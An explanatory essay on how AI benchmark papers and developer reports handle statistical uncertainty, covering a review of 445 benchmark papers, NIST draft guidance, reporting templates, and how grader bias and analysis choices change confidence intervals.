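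The reviewers started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six machine learning and language conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. One expert coded each paper, and a second coded a random sample of 46. Their agreement averaged 0.52 across 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the individual percentages are somewhat rough.

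Only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Miller calculates error bars on the assumption that a benchmark's questions are a random draw from a larger population, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling even in part. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever questions are easy to get. The total share that used convenience sampling is either 39% or 27%, because the paper gives 27.0% in one place as the further share that used it in part and in another as the share that used it at all. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of convenience sampling with a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

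The review describes practice before most of the reforms, since its last papers date from 2024 and Miller's recommendations came out that November. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Nobody appears to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026, and Arawjo was still citing the 16% in September 2026, so there is no trend to measure. Lin and Liu's audit of interpretability papers also covers only one period and has no earlier figure to compare with.

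### What a "yes" on a checklist requires

NeurIPS, one of the six conferences, has asked authors about error bars since 2021. The first version of the question used variation between random seeds as an example, which suits a paper about training a model better than one about testing finished models. Under the later guidelines, authors can answer yes if the results behind their main claims come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also say what kind of variation the error bars capture and how they calculated them. Authors can answer no if they give a reason, such as the cost of repeating the experiment. Authors submitting to the main language conferences answer a similar checklist question, which also covers whether a reported number is an average or a single run.

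An author can truthfully say that a paper reports error bars even when they are too short for its claim. Suppose a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the 164 problems of HumanEval, and a researcher runs the test three times. The variation between runs gives the average score a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which covers only the randomness of the model's answers. For a claim about similar problems that the model hasn't seen, the standard error is about 2.9 points.

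The 16% figure shows that error bars were still not the norm in benchmark papers after several years of requests for them. It combines papers from all six conferences, so it can't show how much difference a checklist makes.

### Software defaults

Software can change reporting practice even among researchers who have never read a paper on error bars. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free framework for running evaluations, prints a standard error beside the accuracy for its standard scoring methods. By default, it treats the questions as independent. It can calculate clustered standard errors, but the user has to specify which questions belong together. For a test such as DROP, Miller's results imply that the default standard error is far too small.

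Other tools are opt-in. HiBayES fits hierarchical models, `bayes_evals` calculates the Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, and `circuitry` runs Shi and colleagues' tests on circuits. These tools make the methods available, but their existence doesn't show that anyone outside the teams that wrote them has adopted them.

Arawjo's package, `evalstats`, is meant to remove the need for statistical expertise. A user supplies a spreadsheet of results, and the software picks an interval, a test and a correction for multiple comparisons based on the type of data and the sample size. Arawjo chose these defaults by simulation. The package gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a stricter rule than most researchers follow.

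Arawjo reports that Weave and promptfoo, two commercial tools for testing applications built on language models, still offered no measure of uncertainty in September 2026. He also criticizes his own earlier tool, ChainForge, because its bar charts lack error bars and so encourage overconfident decisions.

### Official guidance is mostly still in draft

NIST published a draft of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and one of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results.

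According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft divides the variation in a score into the randomness of the model's answers and the choice of questions. Miller's formula makes the same division. The draft also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question, which readers need for paired comparisons.

The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to go further. They thought it treated repeated attempts at a task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. But only repeated attempts can distinguish between two agents that both succeed 70% of the time, where one always fails the same 30% of tasks and the other might fail any task on any day. The first agent's developer can fix those failures or keep the agent away from those tasks. The researchers had tested 14 models with five attempts per task and found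 that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. Guidance from an international group of government institutes was citing the January version in July, and there was no sign of a final one among NIST's news items in early December. NIST has kept adding to the pile. Its report on mixed models, AI 800-3, came out in February. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from August on how organisations can design their own tests. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on a draft about uplift studies, which run until February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term the American government now uses.)

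The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has finished its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and the guidance is its first document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some of the advice matches the checklist in the Oxford-led review almost word for word. Both recommend a precise, operational definition of what a test measures, an acknowledgement of what it leaves out, and a rationale that connects the tasks to the definition. This is good evidence that a research recommendation reached official guidance. It may have passed directly from the review to the guidance, since AI Security Institute staff helped write the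 review and the United Kingdom belongs to the network.

The network also recommends checking in advance whether a test has enough questions, and comparing automated graders with human judgements on a representative sample. But its document doesn't cover interpreting results, where most of the advice on intervals would belong. It also excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The document therefore gives no advice on reporting the answers to many alignment questions, such as how often a model deceives its users.

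### Templates and what developers publish

A reporting template lists the information that should accompany a score. Earlier templates relied on people completing forms, and few did, so Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built one that is filled in automatically from public sources. They list STREAM, a template for the evaluation results in developers' model reports, as one of the schemes that cover only part of what a reader needs. Their system had collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

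For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. The team also compared 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside group had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. No benchmark in the collection had a link to a preregistered plan. Some of these gaps may come from the collection process, which takes many results from leaderboards and could miss settings that a developer stated elsewhere.

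Reporting templates do not necessarily include the statistical reforms. Evaluation Cards flags two organisations' scores for the same model when they differ by more than 5%, whatever the length of the test. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on a 30-question exam, two properly conducted runs would differ by more than that about two times in three. On a test with 10,000 such questions, a gap of 3 points would be over four standard errors but would not be flagged. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule ignores sampling variation. It flagged 94 of the 181 cases with results from several organisations, and nobody can tell how many of those disagreements are due to chance without knowing the number of questions.

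Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a similar shortcut in *Benchmark Health Index*. They collected 158 benchmarks from developers' technical reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and scored each benchmark partly on how well it separates models. They count two models as different if the gap between them exceeds 2% of the range of scores on that benchmark. HumanEval got the maximum score for separation because all four of its models counted as different. But their scores span less than 20 points, so the threshold is under half a point, which is less than the value of a single problem and far below the smallest gaps that Wang found to be significant.

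Besides lacking precision, developers' reports may rely on tests that don't measure what they are meant to. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, is often the only bias test in recent commercial releases. Their ranking of 53 models by BBQ accuracy was more similar to rankings from reasoning tests than to rankings from other bias tests. A developer could therefore report a BBQ score with a correct confidence interval and still mislead readers about bias.

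None of these studies was designed to check whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report alignment results with sample sizes, confidence intervals and paired comparisons, so they cannot show whether that practice has improved. Elsewhere, Meta published confidence intervals in its Llama 3 report, with the errors that Miller found, and METR publishes them for its time horizons. Answering the question for alignment would require a review like the Oxford one that covers model reports instead of conference papers and codes several years of them in the same way.

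### Other reasons for reporting to improve

If such a review did find an improvement, the cause might be something other than statisticians' work, such as regulation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company that follows the code has a reason to document its tests even if its staff have not read any papers on error bars.

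Tests have also become more expensive, so they have fewer tasks. When a benchmark has 30 tasks, each one is worth more than 3 points, and a researcher can see that a lead of one task means little. Higher costs may therefore lead researchers to report intervals even if their views about statistics haven't changed.

Social scientists arrived at about the same time, with their own tradition of measurement. Desai and colleagues adapted an approach that two psychologists published in 1959. In their version, tests of the same concept should rank models similarly, and should agree less with tests of other concepts. Across 56 benchmarks, tests of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with each other as much as tests of the same capability did. The team also used item response theory, and calculated its intervals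 by resampling whole families of models, a precaution a statistician would have recommended.

A reform's content gives some indication of its origin. The question-level results and two-part variance in the NIST draft resemble the statisticians' proposals. The international guidance's demand for clear definitions is closer to psychological testing, which the Oxford-led review explicitly drew on. But the groups overlap. Luettgau worked on both HiBayES and that review, and Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, co-wrote both Evaluation Cards and the study of 56 benchmarks. Researchers inside machine learning had also complained about missing error bars for years, as the conference checklists show. There is no count after 2024, so any division of the credit would be a guess.

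### Ritual error bars

Some critics expect checklists to produce error bars that satisfy reviewers without helping readers. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their proposed sections on identification assumptions could also become boilerplate. The worry is reasonable, because the same data can give very different intervals, and a checklist doesn't specify which one to report.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much the choice affects the results. Both work in a statistics department, and they presented the paper at a workshop on hypothesis testing at ICML, one of the conferences in the Oxford-led review. They analysed 15 models on MMLU, the general knowledge test, using 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt, which gave 570,000 answers per model. Treating every answer as independent made the intervals so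 narrow that even models with close scores in the middle of the table were clearly distinguishable.

Neuhof and Benjamini then treated each model's average score on a subject as one observation, leaving 57 observations per model. The average gaps between models stayed the same, but the uncertainty grew, and three models could now plausibly rank fourth. The earlier analysis applies only to these questions and wordings, while this one extends to subjects outside the test. A paper reporting either analysis could answer yes on the NeurIPS checklist. They also suggest setting a margin, such as 2 points, below which two models count as equivalent.

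Automated graders create a different problem, because their biases can make equally good models appear to differ. Suppose people would pass half the answers from each of two models, but the grader favors long answers and passes 55% of those from the wordier model. With 2,000 answers from each, the 5-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is significant by a standard test. Grading more answers would make the false result look stronger. Arawjo demonstrates this with a real grader that produced a highly significant but false finding, even though its agreement with people counted as "substantial" by the usual convention. In his simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was often greatest when agreement was "almost perfect", so the high agreement that authors usually report can be false reassurance.

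This is more a reason to improve the checklist's questions than to drop the checklist. When a report states how it calculated an interval, readers can correct it, as Miller and Wang did with Meta's. Publishing the result for every question is more useful, because readers can then regroup the answers by subject or passage and recalculate the interval. The NeurIPS guidelines already call for authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture. They could also call for authors to state which questions, models or users the conclusion is meant to cover, so that reviewers could check whether the error bars match the conclusion.
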